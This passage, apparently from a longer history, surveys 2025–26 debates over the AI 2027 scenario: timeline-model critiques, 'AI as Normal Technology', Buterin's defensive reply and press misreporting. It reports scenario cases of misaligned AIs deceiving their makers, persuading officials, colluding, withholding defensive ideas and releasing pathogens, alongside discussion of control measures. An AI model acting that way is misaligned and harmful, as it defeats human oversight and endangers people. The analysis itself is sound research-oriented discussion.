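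Lifland and Kokotajlo maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was still a serious possibility, which is a fair description of a 30% chance. They called their model the "least bad" one available, said that publishing it let others see and criticize their reasoning, and challenged critics to do better. titotal declined to offer a forecast because he thought any he made would be shaky too. He did enter *Slopworld*, a scenario about mediocre AI, in AI 2027's contest, but he said it was not a forecast.

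The AI Futures Project also argued that mistakes of this size are normal in a young field. It cited an older model of AI takeoff by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which correcting some key numbers moves the median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. This example excuses the mistakes, but it also supports titotal's critique, because if correcting a respected model can shift its date by ten years, nobody should put much trust in the exact year any such model gives.

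Some readers friendly to the project disliked the "least bad" defense. One wrote on LessWrong that straightforward extrapolations of measured trends are a different kind of evidence from graphs of the intuitions of smart people with a good record. He had given the intuitions some weight but felt that the supplement had passed them off as extrapolations. Mowshowitz agreed that being the least bad isn't enough if the whole field is poor, but he thought the model was good enough to be useful.

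Lifland said he had tried not to adjust the inputs to suit what he already believed, but had probably done so to some extent. He also said that having so many free choices was a reason to distrust the forecast. He hesitated to add a prominent warning because he feared that people outside his community would then think the model useless, though he admitted that this might be a rationalization. In December 2025, he and his co-authors added a prominent warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

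Kokotajlo's account of the project's origins makes that warning more important. His original median of 2027 came from general arguments and a crude early version of the second model. The later modeling helped push that median back a year, but the team mostly used it to check that 2027 was still plausible. The model therefore did not produce the date in the title, although Kokotajlo said the team would have rewritten the story if the results had ruled that year out. Lifland estimated that the model received about 5% of the effort that went into the scenario.

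This also makes the long list of reviewers less reassuring. Lifland thought almost none of them had looked at the timelines write-up, and no one raised the problems titotal found. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that warnings about AI need formal modeling and traditional peer review. Mowshowitz answered, "This is the peer! This is the review!" He had a point, because titotal probably examined the model more closely than a journal would have. But the critique came two months after publication, when AI 2027 had already had a million visitors. One of Mowshowitz's readers noted that peer review normally happens before publication, and that most people who will ever read AI 2027 have already read the uncorrected version.

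Mowshowitz also objected to titotal's tone, above all to the word "bad" in the title. He thought the critique changed the dates in AI 2027 but not its basic account of events. The AI Futures Project then replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which gave dates three to five years later, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before coding is fully automated.

### Acting on a flawed model

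titotal did not mind people building rough models. He minded that people had based life decisions on this one. In physics, he wrote, a model needs a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it, and this one had neither. He recommended plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" about AI, and warned against actions that could blow up in people's faces if they turn out to be badly wrong.

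Mowshowitz saw this as the main disagreement. He argued that nobody can forecast human affairs to the standards of physics, but people have to make decisions anyway, and the alternative to a weak model is usually a made-up number or no number at all. The AI Futures Project made the same argument with the example of a student deciding whether to go to law school, which requires a large sacrifice now for a benefit spread over a career. The student implicitly assumes that AGI is far away if they enroll without considering it, or that it could be near if they refuse any commitment this demanding. Lifland thought it better to state a probability, such as a 10% chance of AGI before graduation, and check whether the decision still makes sense.

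He agreed with titotal about robust plans but found the advice hard to apply. "Extreme uncertainty" could mean spreading the probability of AGI evenly over the next 1,000 years or giving some weight to the short timelines of people who work at AI companies, and these lead to very different plans. In his view, a robust plan also has to work in a world like AI 2027's.

A writer who works on AI governance added that most people were doing nothing about AI, so he didn't consider the few who had reacted to AI 2027 the reckless ones. The life changes he found, such as saving less for a few years or putting off having children, seemed to him to be reasonable hedges. He also doubted that robust plans exist in his own field, because someone who expects AGI within a few years should try to join the current administration now, while someone who expects it in 30 years should build up expertise first.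 A compromise between the two, he argued, may do badly in both cases.

titotal's advice can be made more precise. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* suggested that people who distrust probabilities really want to consider a whole set of plausible probabilities, and choose the plan that does best under the least favorable one. To use invented numbers, say law school is worth 10 if AGI stays away long enough and −5 if it doesn't, and not going is worth 0. With a 10% chance of early AGI, going is worth 8.5 on average. If the student thinks the chance could be anything from 5% to 70%, the worst case for going is −0.5, and the cautious choice is to stay out. The cautious rule can therefore make someone act more on short timelines than a forecaster would.

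If good evidence then shows that the chance is at most 50%, the worst case rises to 2.5, and the student should go. This is why the same reader mostly sided with the AI Futures Project. Even under a cautious rule, a model helps if it narrows the range. But the timeline model narrowed the range without good reason. Anyone who treated its 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 as firm in April 2025 was relying on a number that later corrections cut nearly in half.

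## Disputes over how AI spreads and who can defend against it, April to November 2025

titotal disputed only the dates in AI 2027. Two other critiques from 2025 would apply even if every date in the story were right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that a very capable AI inside a company would quickly transform the world outside it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted much of the world in the story but not its assumption that people would have no defense against the AI.

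### The steps from invention to use

The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* on 15 April 2025, twelve days after AI 2027. They argue that AI's effects will take decades and that AI is a tool people can keep under control. By "normal" they don't mean that the effects will be small, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They describe their view as a median expectation and give no probabilities.

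They argue that a new capability changes the economy only after passing through several stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which share the essay's title, give an example and a measure of progress for each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
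| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps professionals | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

The time-horizon data behind AI 2027's timeline model belong in the first row. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against mistaking progress in that row for progress in the other three, as they had in response to Aschenbrenner's forecast. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but practicing law consists mostly of work that no exam measures.

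Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained from it only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor saw early signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

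The capability-reliability gap is the difference between what an AI can do and what it does dependably. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis, which nobody can know in advance. Developers often discover such faults only by using a system in the real world.

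That is also why Narayanan and Kapoor think AI cannot learn everything inside a laboratory. The program AlphaZero could teach itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because each mistake could kill someone. Much of what an organization knows is not written down, and new knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies will not let AI companies expand freely.

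This argument is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences and weakest where a computer can check the work. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but appeared modest. That judgment was out of date within about a year. Software is an awkward exception to their argument because AI companies build AI by writing software.

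### Control without out-thinking the AI

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that a sufficiently capable AI will gain power, so they try to make sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power.

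Many of their methods come from ordinary engineering. Under the cybersecurity rule of "least privilege", a program gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a preset limit, auditors test it before and during use, and simpler, more dependable AIs can monitor more capable ones. None of these methods requires a person to predict or outwit the AI. They also expect companies to want such controls, since a badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has the best safety record, pulled ahead of its more aggressive rival Cruise.

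They also object to the usual comparison between AI and an unaided person, since people will have AI tools too. A chess player with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves, but they think few real tasks depend that much on raw calculation. They made two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

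The second prediction matters for AI 2027 because Agent-5 gains its power largely by winning over officials. But those officials believe that trusting Agent-5 is good for them, and persuading people of that is easier than persuading them to do something they know is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own study, but military rivalry is a large part of why the characters in AI 2027 hurry.

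### The AI Futures Project's answer

Alexander and his colleagues replied that summer in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They thought Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users of AI, such as hospitals and courts, but that the most aggressive users would determine how fast AI spreads. They cited a study finding that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another finding that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They also cited Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, which had called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. After the company briefly took it down, millions of people went back to asking it questions.

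Narayanan and Kapoor responded on 9 September in a guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They objected that people can have access to a tool without relying on it. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but that included using it to transcribe notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT's more capable "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day.

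These figures weaken the AI Futures Project's claims about doctors but not its better argument, that its scenario needs only the AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly. The companies are lightly regulated, know how to use their own models and can start the day a model is ready. The Defense Department had also just signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies, which AI 2027 had not expected until late 2026.

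On the limits to learning, the AI Futures Project pointed out that teenagers can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, some of them in ten or twenty hours. Self-driving cars may have needed two decades because present AI learns little from each example, and future AI could do better. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles replied that students may be reusing abilities they already have, since they steer correctly without instruction even though the correct movement is counterintuitive. The comparison is therefore imperfect, but Narayanan and Kapoor had not shown that AI must always need as much experience as it does now.

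The dispute over forecasting came closest to a simple misunderstanding. The AI Futures Project argued that humans did not evolve on the African savanna to be perfect forecasters, and that each generation's best forecasters have beaten the previous generation's. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter that they had never treated human ability as a matter of biology, and that they expect people who use forecasting tools to improve as the tools do. On this reading, their prediction is about whether an AI could beat a human team that has its own AI, and most of the AI Futures Project's reply doesn't address that.

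The AI Futures Project agreed that controls such as audits and restricted access are useful while AI is near human level. It compared using them against a much more capable AI to using a secure website to keep out the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Spy agencies have good computer security but still check whether their own staff work for the enemy. The analogy supports doing both control and alignment work, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose the latter. It doesn't show how capable AI would have to be for ordinary controls to fail.

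The last dispute was about how to act on a risk that nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero, just as better measurements settled whether an asteroid tracked in early 2025 would hit the Earth. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, their argument implies that laws against catastrophic harm from AGI would be premature and misdirected. The AI Futures Project answered that in early March 2020, predictions of a Covid-19 pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions, and people who waited for proof prepared too late. This is a good argument against treating uncertainty as safety, but it is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor's actual proposal to make society more resilient to many kinds of shock.

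### The premise on which they part

Readers kept looking for a position halfway between the two camps. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they thought this was hard because each camp has its own assumptions, vocabulary and standards of evidence, which support one another. Someone who takes a piece from each may end up with a view that contradicts itself. They added that if they were wrong, they would probably be wrong "wholesale". They also denied that they were at the skeptical end of the range, since they had compared AI to electricity in the second sentence of their essay.

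The most important difference, though, is the fairly narrow question of whether research inside AI companies can run far ahead of the rest of the economy. The AI Futures Project calls this its key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. It expects AI to automate AI research within two to ten years, and the resulting superintelligence to help remove barriers outside the companies, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. If that happens, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms before then would hardly matter.

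Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself without human help, but they said their argument did not depend on this. Even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, they argued, a better technical design would not remove the obstacles to building and using powerful AI, because those obstacles lie outside the system.

They are more cautious in a footnote to the guide, where they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. The footnote is more convincing than the main text, because if AI in a laboratory became much better at learning from little data, it would need less of the slow experience their argument depends on.

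The AI Futures Project, however, has to defend two claims: that AI can automate research inside a company, and that the resulting AI can act effectively in a world it has had little practice in. Evidence from 2026 that AI speeds up research supports the first claim but not the second. To support the second, the AI Futures Project notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, which already give its makers far more contact with the outside world than AlphaZero had. Nobody knows how much an AI could learn from those conversations about running a factory or an army.

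### The joint article of November 2025

In July 2025 Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research center in Washington, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future but found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was also there, then drafted a statement with both teams. They revised it and published it in Asterisk in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed for AI 2027.

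The article has eleven points of agreement, the first six of which concern what AI is and will be like. Several of the eleven depend on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything they do faster and more cheaply.

| What both teams agreed | What they still disputed |
|---|---|
| Until strong AGI exists, AI is a normal technology: it works mostly as a tool and spreads gradually | The AI 2027 team thinks this may stop being true somewhat earlier |
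| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether companies can build it without long feedback from the real world |
| AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How far benchmark scores are from real usefulness |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple tasks then | How long such failures will last |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
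| Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls can still work on superhuman AI |

The other five points are about policy. Both teams want to keep current AIs from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. They want the companies that build the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, allow independent audits and protect whistleblowers. They want governments to hire enough technical experts to follow what those companies are doing. They think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, because people benefit from it and learn about its faults. They also think a rapid, secret rise in AI capabilities would be dangerous, so governments should watch for one.

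The last point is the most surprising because Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such a rise. They could still support the policy because public information about capabilities and accidents is useful whether or not it happens. Both teams could therefore ask a legislature for the same disclosure law without resolving their disagreement about 2027.

Some of the agreement came about because the forecasters had changed their forecasts. By November, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. The AI 2027 team said they agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029. Both teams said they would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not be trusted to book a flight to Paris.

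Two predictions that the teams shared later looked wrong. They wrote that AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI, but in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, described "mounting evidence" that agents could do so on certain kinds of tasks. Both teams also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By the end of 2026, AI's results in mathematics had made that prediction look too cautious.

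Narayanan and Kapoor say that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". The Asterisk article gives no equally clear condition for rejecting the AI 2027 team's view. The team's members think strong AGI is more likely than not within a decade, so its absence by 2035 would count against them, but only moderately. A better test follows from their own argument. If AI came to do nearly all the research at an AI company and progress barely sped up, they would be wrong about how AI progress accelerates, whenever this happened. Both teams said they were working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures sooner.

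### Buterin's case for the defense

The joint article left open whether anything could restrain an AI much more capable than people, a question Buterin had given his own answer to on 10 July 2025. The speed of adoption also affects defense. Kapoor and Narayanan later conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt a technology. Defenders often do, because protections such as a building's filter work only once someone has installed them.

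In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) expected superhuman AI later than 2027 but set the question of timing aside. He objected that in the race ending, the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay about the same, even though the scenario also has cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

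Buterin begins with biological attack. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens, waits until almost everyone carries them, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin proposes three measures to slow the spread. Better air filtering and ultraviolet lamps might cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant infection tests by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, and he puts the likely range at 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

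The claim about measles holds only near the top of his range. Without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut brings that number down to one or fewer, and the outbreak dies out. After a tenfold cut, each person still infects 1.2 to 1.8 others, so the disease keeps spreading. An AI could also design something more contagious than measles.

His stronger argument is that the plan in the story works only if nobody notices the pathogens for weeks, and that monitors sequencing all the genetic material in the air could detect a virus no one has seen before. Buterin argues that a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose, though he doesn't claim that people would fare well in such a war. He grants that his biological defenses do not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized drones, but he thinks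 neither would allow such a sudden and complete victory.

He says three things must be true for any of this to work. Local authorities, not puppets of Consensus-1, must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once. And it must not control public discussion so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Many security experts consider the second condition hopeless, and Buterin admits that he is more optimistic than they are. He argues that an attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder will find many bugs. But if everyone has one, developers can run it before they release their code, eventually leaving little for attackers to find. He supports this with a graph of falling bug rates that he got from an AI research tool, which is thin evidence. AI 2027 describes 100 million superintelligent copies that think 2,400 times faster than people. Buterin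 also argues that if they cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence is much weaker than the story assumes.

To counter persuasion, he wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices, serves their interests, and warns them when someone is manipulating them. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for scams and rumors. With this kind of help, a person facing a superhuman persuader would have an AI analyst only slightly less capable than the persuader. Getting such tools to everyone by 2030 would be very hard, but he thinks equipping the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions might be enough.

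His argument leads him to some of the same policies as the AI 2027 team, including alignment research, transparency and slowing down superintelligence. But it also leads him to see more risk in opposing open-source AI or racing China, because he thinks defense is hopeless mainly when one party gets far ahead of everyone else.

### Kokotajlo's reply

The next day, Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, copied the post to LessWrong and commented on it passage by passage. He agreed with Buterin about open source and the danger of relying on a single dominant AI. He also conceded that the real event would probably be messier than a clean biological strike, and explained the team had been under pressure to keep the story simple and short.

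His main objection was that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The slightly weaker analyst that is supposed to protect people would have to come from OpenBrain, whose AIs are secretly working against them, or from DeepCent, whose AIs are also misaligned. New medicines and sensors would come from the same AIs, which could leave out whatever might stop them. He also argued that good defenses would not be enough to win. Even if no one could hack France's power grid, France would still face a robot army built by the combined industries of the United States and China.

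This answers Buterin if the story's earlier steps have already happened. It also shows that the race ending depends on a step missing from the text. Buterin had asked, in effect, what happened to all the other AIs. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he remembered, AI 2027 did not cover this, but he imagined the leading companies buying, absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028. Without that consolidation, a rival with a trustworthy AI might still exist.

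Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagreed about how large a lead defenders could overcome. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too much. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that. Davidson, whose model of takeoff the AI Futures Project had cited in its reply to titotal, wrote that building the factories and robots for a takeover would take years, so defenders who were six months behind could still catch up. He saw this as a reason against merging all AI work into one project, as the President does in the slowdown ending.

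Davidson also doubted that an AI could secretly hold back the best defenses. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising ideas and have human experts draw up their own list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, they would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI could do much more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but the public can't tell whether its inaction is sinister or ordinary. He thought OpenBrain's staff would be equally unsure about their AI. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought this comparison underrated the staff's influence. If all of OpenBrain insisted on defensive work, they would have as much influence over the AI as the government and most of civil society together would have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this, but said he had been imagining leaders who trust the AI and a few worried employees who don't.

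Having more AI companies would not guarantee a trustworthy AI either. Finnveden warned that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might do better by informing on the others, especially if people could offer it a deal backed by law. Finnveden thought people were unlikely to offer enough.

Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write his own version of AI 2027, with a page on defenses people could start building now, a page on where events diverge and up to three pages on how the misaligned AIs fail. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the protective tools, and when. That is a fair question for any defense plan, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who had received similar requests, wrote in September that writing this kind of scenario is "only a meaningful activity" within the other side's worldview. Buterin's defense would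 also be harder to tell as a story because it consists of many separate measures in many places, none of which is essential.

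## Later dates, a disputed title and the authors' own grading, November 2025 to February 2026

In November 2025, the month of the joint article, Kokotajlo wrote on X that things "seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He added that his team's dates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario and were now a bit later still. This was his second revision since the launch. In August, in a post that FutureSearch quotes, he had moved his median from 2028 to 2029, partly because of better timeline models and partly because progress had been slightly slower than he expected.

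On 22 November, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". Misunderstandings continued. The team published a new model with later dates at the end of December, and in January newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had predicted doom in 2027 and was changing his mind.

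### What the new model changed

In April 2025 the team used one model for the arrival of the superhuman coder and another for the takeoff that follows. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 combines the two and runs in three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI good enough that a company using it with no human coders would work as fast as one with human coders and no AI. This is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, which also had to be thirty times as fast as the best engineer. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all AI research without people. This requires "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The third stage runs from the SAR to superintelligence.

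The first stage still extends METR's time-horizon trend, but the projected trend slows if computing power and staff grow more slowly, and speeds up if AI accelerates research or longer tasks become easier to master.

With Lifland's inputs all set to their middle values, the old time-horizon model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to expecting less help from AI before it can do all the coding. It attributes about one year each to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, to counting the computing power that experiments need, and to new estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons.

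The two-year shift has two causes. First, the team had unknowingly built the old model on the assumption that if AI made research twice as fast, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. In practice, each improvement tends to take more research than the last, so a fixed boost has less and less effect. Second, the old model overestimated how much AIs would help on the way to the superhuman coder. About half of that overestimate came from the bug the team found because of titotal's critique.

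Only about 0.6 years of the five-year delay came from time horizons at 80% reliability growing more slowly than the team had predicted. The AI Futures Project says better modeling changed its views more than new evidence did. So the delay came mostly from correcting the April 2025 model, and only slightly from finding that AI was progressing slowly. This supports titotal's criticism that the model was bad more than it supports claims that AI had stalled.

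The new model also predicts a slower takeoff. In the old model, once AI did all the research, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before, so progress kept accelerating. In the new model's middle case, improvements in research taste alone don't sustain that acceleration, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Growth in computing power still contributes to progress, and the model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

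In its own forecasts, the team adjusts the model's output to account for factors the model omits. The table gives the medians of these forecasts, most of them from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and the model's announcement. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecaster | Superhuman coder, as of April 2025 | Automated Coder, as of winter 2025–26 | AGI, as of April 2025 | AGI, as of January 2026 |
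|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2029 | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2030 | Mid-2032 | 2031 | January 2035 |

Comparing the two coding columns understates the change, because the second milestone is easier to reach. The AGI columns are more comparable. If "2028" means the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project assumes in its graph, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half.

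Over a longer period, both men's forecasts had mostly moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median was around 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, and it stayed there for two years. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. The later dates they gave in 2025 reversed a small part of those changes.

Kokotajlo accepted the model's later dates somewhat reluctantly. His intuition was still that the Automated Coder was at most five years away, and he expected much the same sequence of events as in AI 2027, "just maybe taking a year or two longer to play out". He mostly went with the model because he thought his intuitions were probably wrong. He also said that private information made him expect to move his dates earlier in his next revision, and he did.

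### A year on the cover

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is at least as worried about superintelligence as the authors, was among the title's sharpest critics. He thought that calling the scenario "AI 2027" made the authors look like prophets and drew attention in 2025, but would damage their credibility in 2027, along with that of other people warning about AI. He had not complained at the time because he expected no one to listen.

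Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had asked. The team had chosen it after surveying its members. Kokotajlo's favorite was "What 2027 Looks Like", modeled on the title of his 2021 post, but others persuaded him that the title should be short and contain the number. In hindsight, he thought the only better option had been "What Superintelligence Looks Like". One reader objected that this title would have described the scenario poorly, since only a few paragraphs cover what a superintelligence is like and most of the text is about when powerful AI arrives.

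Another reader thought the title would hardly matter, because nobody will mind the year if AI is plainly on an extraordinary course by the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" would have looked just as bad if it isn't. That may be true of the authors' long-term reputation, but it doesn't help someone who read the title in April 2025 and wanted to know what the authors believed.

The authors' defense is that 2027 was their mode, that their medians were later and that they said so on the website. All three claims are true, but the disclosure was weak. The first footnote on the front page, as quoted in a June 2025 comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis, states that the team's median for AGI was "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts" and that the story showed "something like our mode". It gives no years and refers readers to the timelines supplement, which included the medians of Lifland and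 Jurkovic, who wrote it, but not that of Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027. Attentive readers did understand that the medians were later. In MIRI's April 2025 review, Harms observed that nobody associated with the scenario, except perhaps Jurkovic, seemed to expect events to move as fast as it depicted.

The more visible text supported the opposite reading. The foreword calls the scenario the team's "best guess" and its goal "predictive accuracy". A box further down is headed "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027". Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but he began his summary with "we think" and forecast an intelligence explosion in 2027 and superintelligence by early 2028, without giving probabilities. Kokotajlo had used "we predict" with a 2027 date in the *New York Times*.

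The authors never confidently predicted AGI by 2027, so they had no such prediction to abandon, but the title, a heading and the summary, read in the ordinary way, suggest that they did. The word "mode" also sounds stronger than it is, since the single most likely year can still have a low probability. In another passage that FutureSearch quotes, from the summer of 2025, Lifland put the chance of AGI by 2027 at about 15–20%, which means he thought it much more likely that AGI would not arrive by then.

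In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview released in August, Lifland gave a better reason for choosing one year. He said a vague story is more likely to be true, but working through events in detail produces specific hypotheses that are valuable even if each is unlikely. Nearly everyone on the team had considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it. That is a good reason for putting dates in the story, but the authors could still have added a line beside the title giving each person's median.

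### "Now he's changing his timeline"

Press coverage of the revision began in the first week of January 2026. On 7 January, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) ran under the line "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". The *Guardian* reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The *Independent*, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Washington Post* and the business magazine *Inc* also covered the story.

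On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a correction, which sorts the errors into three kinds:

- The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Mirror* implied that the team had been confident of a milestone in 2027.
- The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Post* and the *Mirror* compared the old mode with a new figure of another kind. They took the date that the new model gives when every input has its middle value, and the *Post* also used Kokotajlo's new medians.
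- The same four publications presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site displayed results with Lifland's inputs by default.

Together, these errors make a modest revision look dramatic. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Comparing the mode of 2027 with 2034, a superintelligence date based on Lifland's inputs, gives a delay of seven years.

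The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* shows how this could happen to a fairly careful reporter. The article correctly describes 2027 as the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding, and quotes Kokotajlo's statement that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication. But it then compares 2027 with "the 2030s" for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, and calls this a delay of about three years, which doesn't fit those dates. It also presents Kokotajlo's post as an explanation of the December model, though he wrote it in November.

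*Inc* was much less accurate. Its article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), as copied on a blog, begins by saying that Kokotajlo predicted the world would end in April 2027. But in the scenario, the AI kills people in mid-2030, and only in one of the two endings. The article also says that the authors "are going back on their predictions".

The team accepted a small part of the blame. It called the comparison of a mode with a median wrong but "tricky", because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It changed the model's website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first. It also wrote to the publications, but only one replied, denying any mistake in its article.

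Voss (2026) repeated the error in October 2026, after it had been corrected. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* reported that in January Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Both years are wrong. His median was 2028 when AI 2027 was published, and in January it was December 2030.

Some skeptics thought the delay mattered little. In *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), posted on a skeptics' blog on 22 January, the writer called the scenario an unlikely worst case but found its basic elements individually plausible. He considered the timeline, which other experts criticized most, a small problem. He asked whether adding twenty years would make readers feel much better, though he granted that people need time to prepare. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks a later date removes the danger, but it is a more forgiving standard than the authors had set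 for themselves, since a twenty-year delay would make their forecast badly wrong.

### How the authors graded 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on 12 February, comparing the first nine months of the scenario with what had happened. They reported that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, and raised that figure to about 75% in July. They thought most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

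Each measurable prediction gets a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it took twice as long as in the scenario. For example, the scenario has the leading AI company reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after AI 2027 came out at the beginning of April. OpenAI, worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, reached $500 billion in October, after six to seven months. Dividing the first interval by the second gives a multiplier between about 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the exact dates. Lifland later gave it as 44%.

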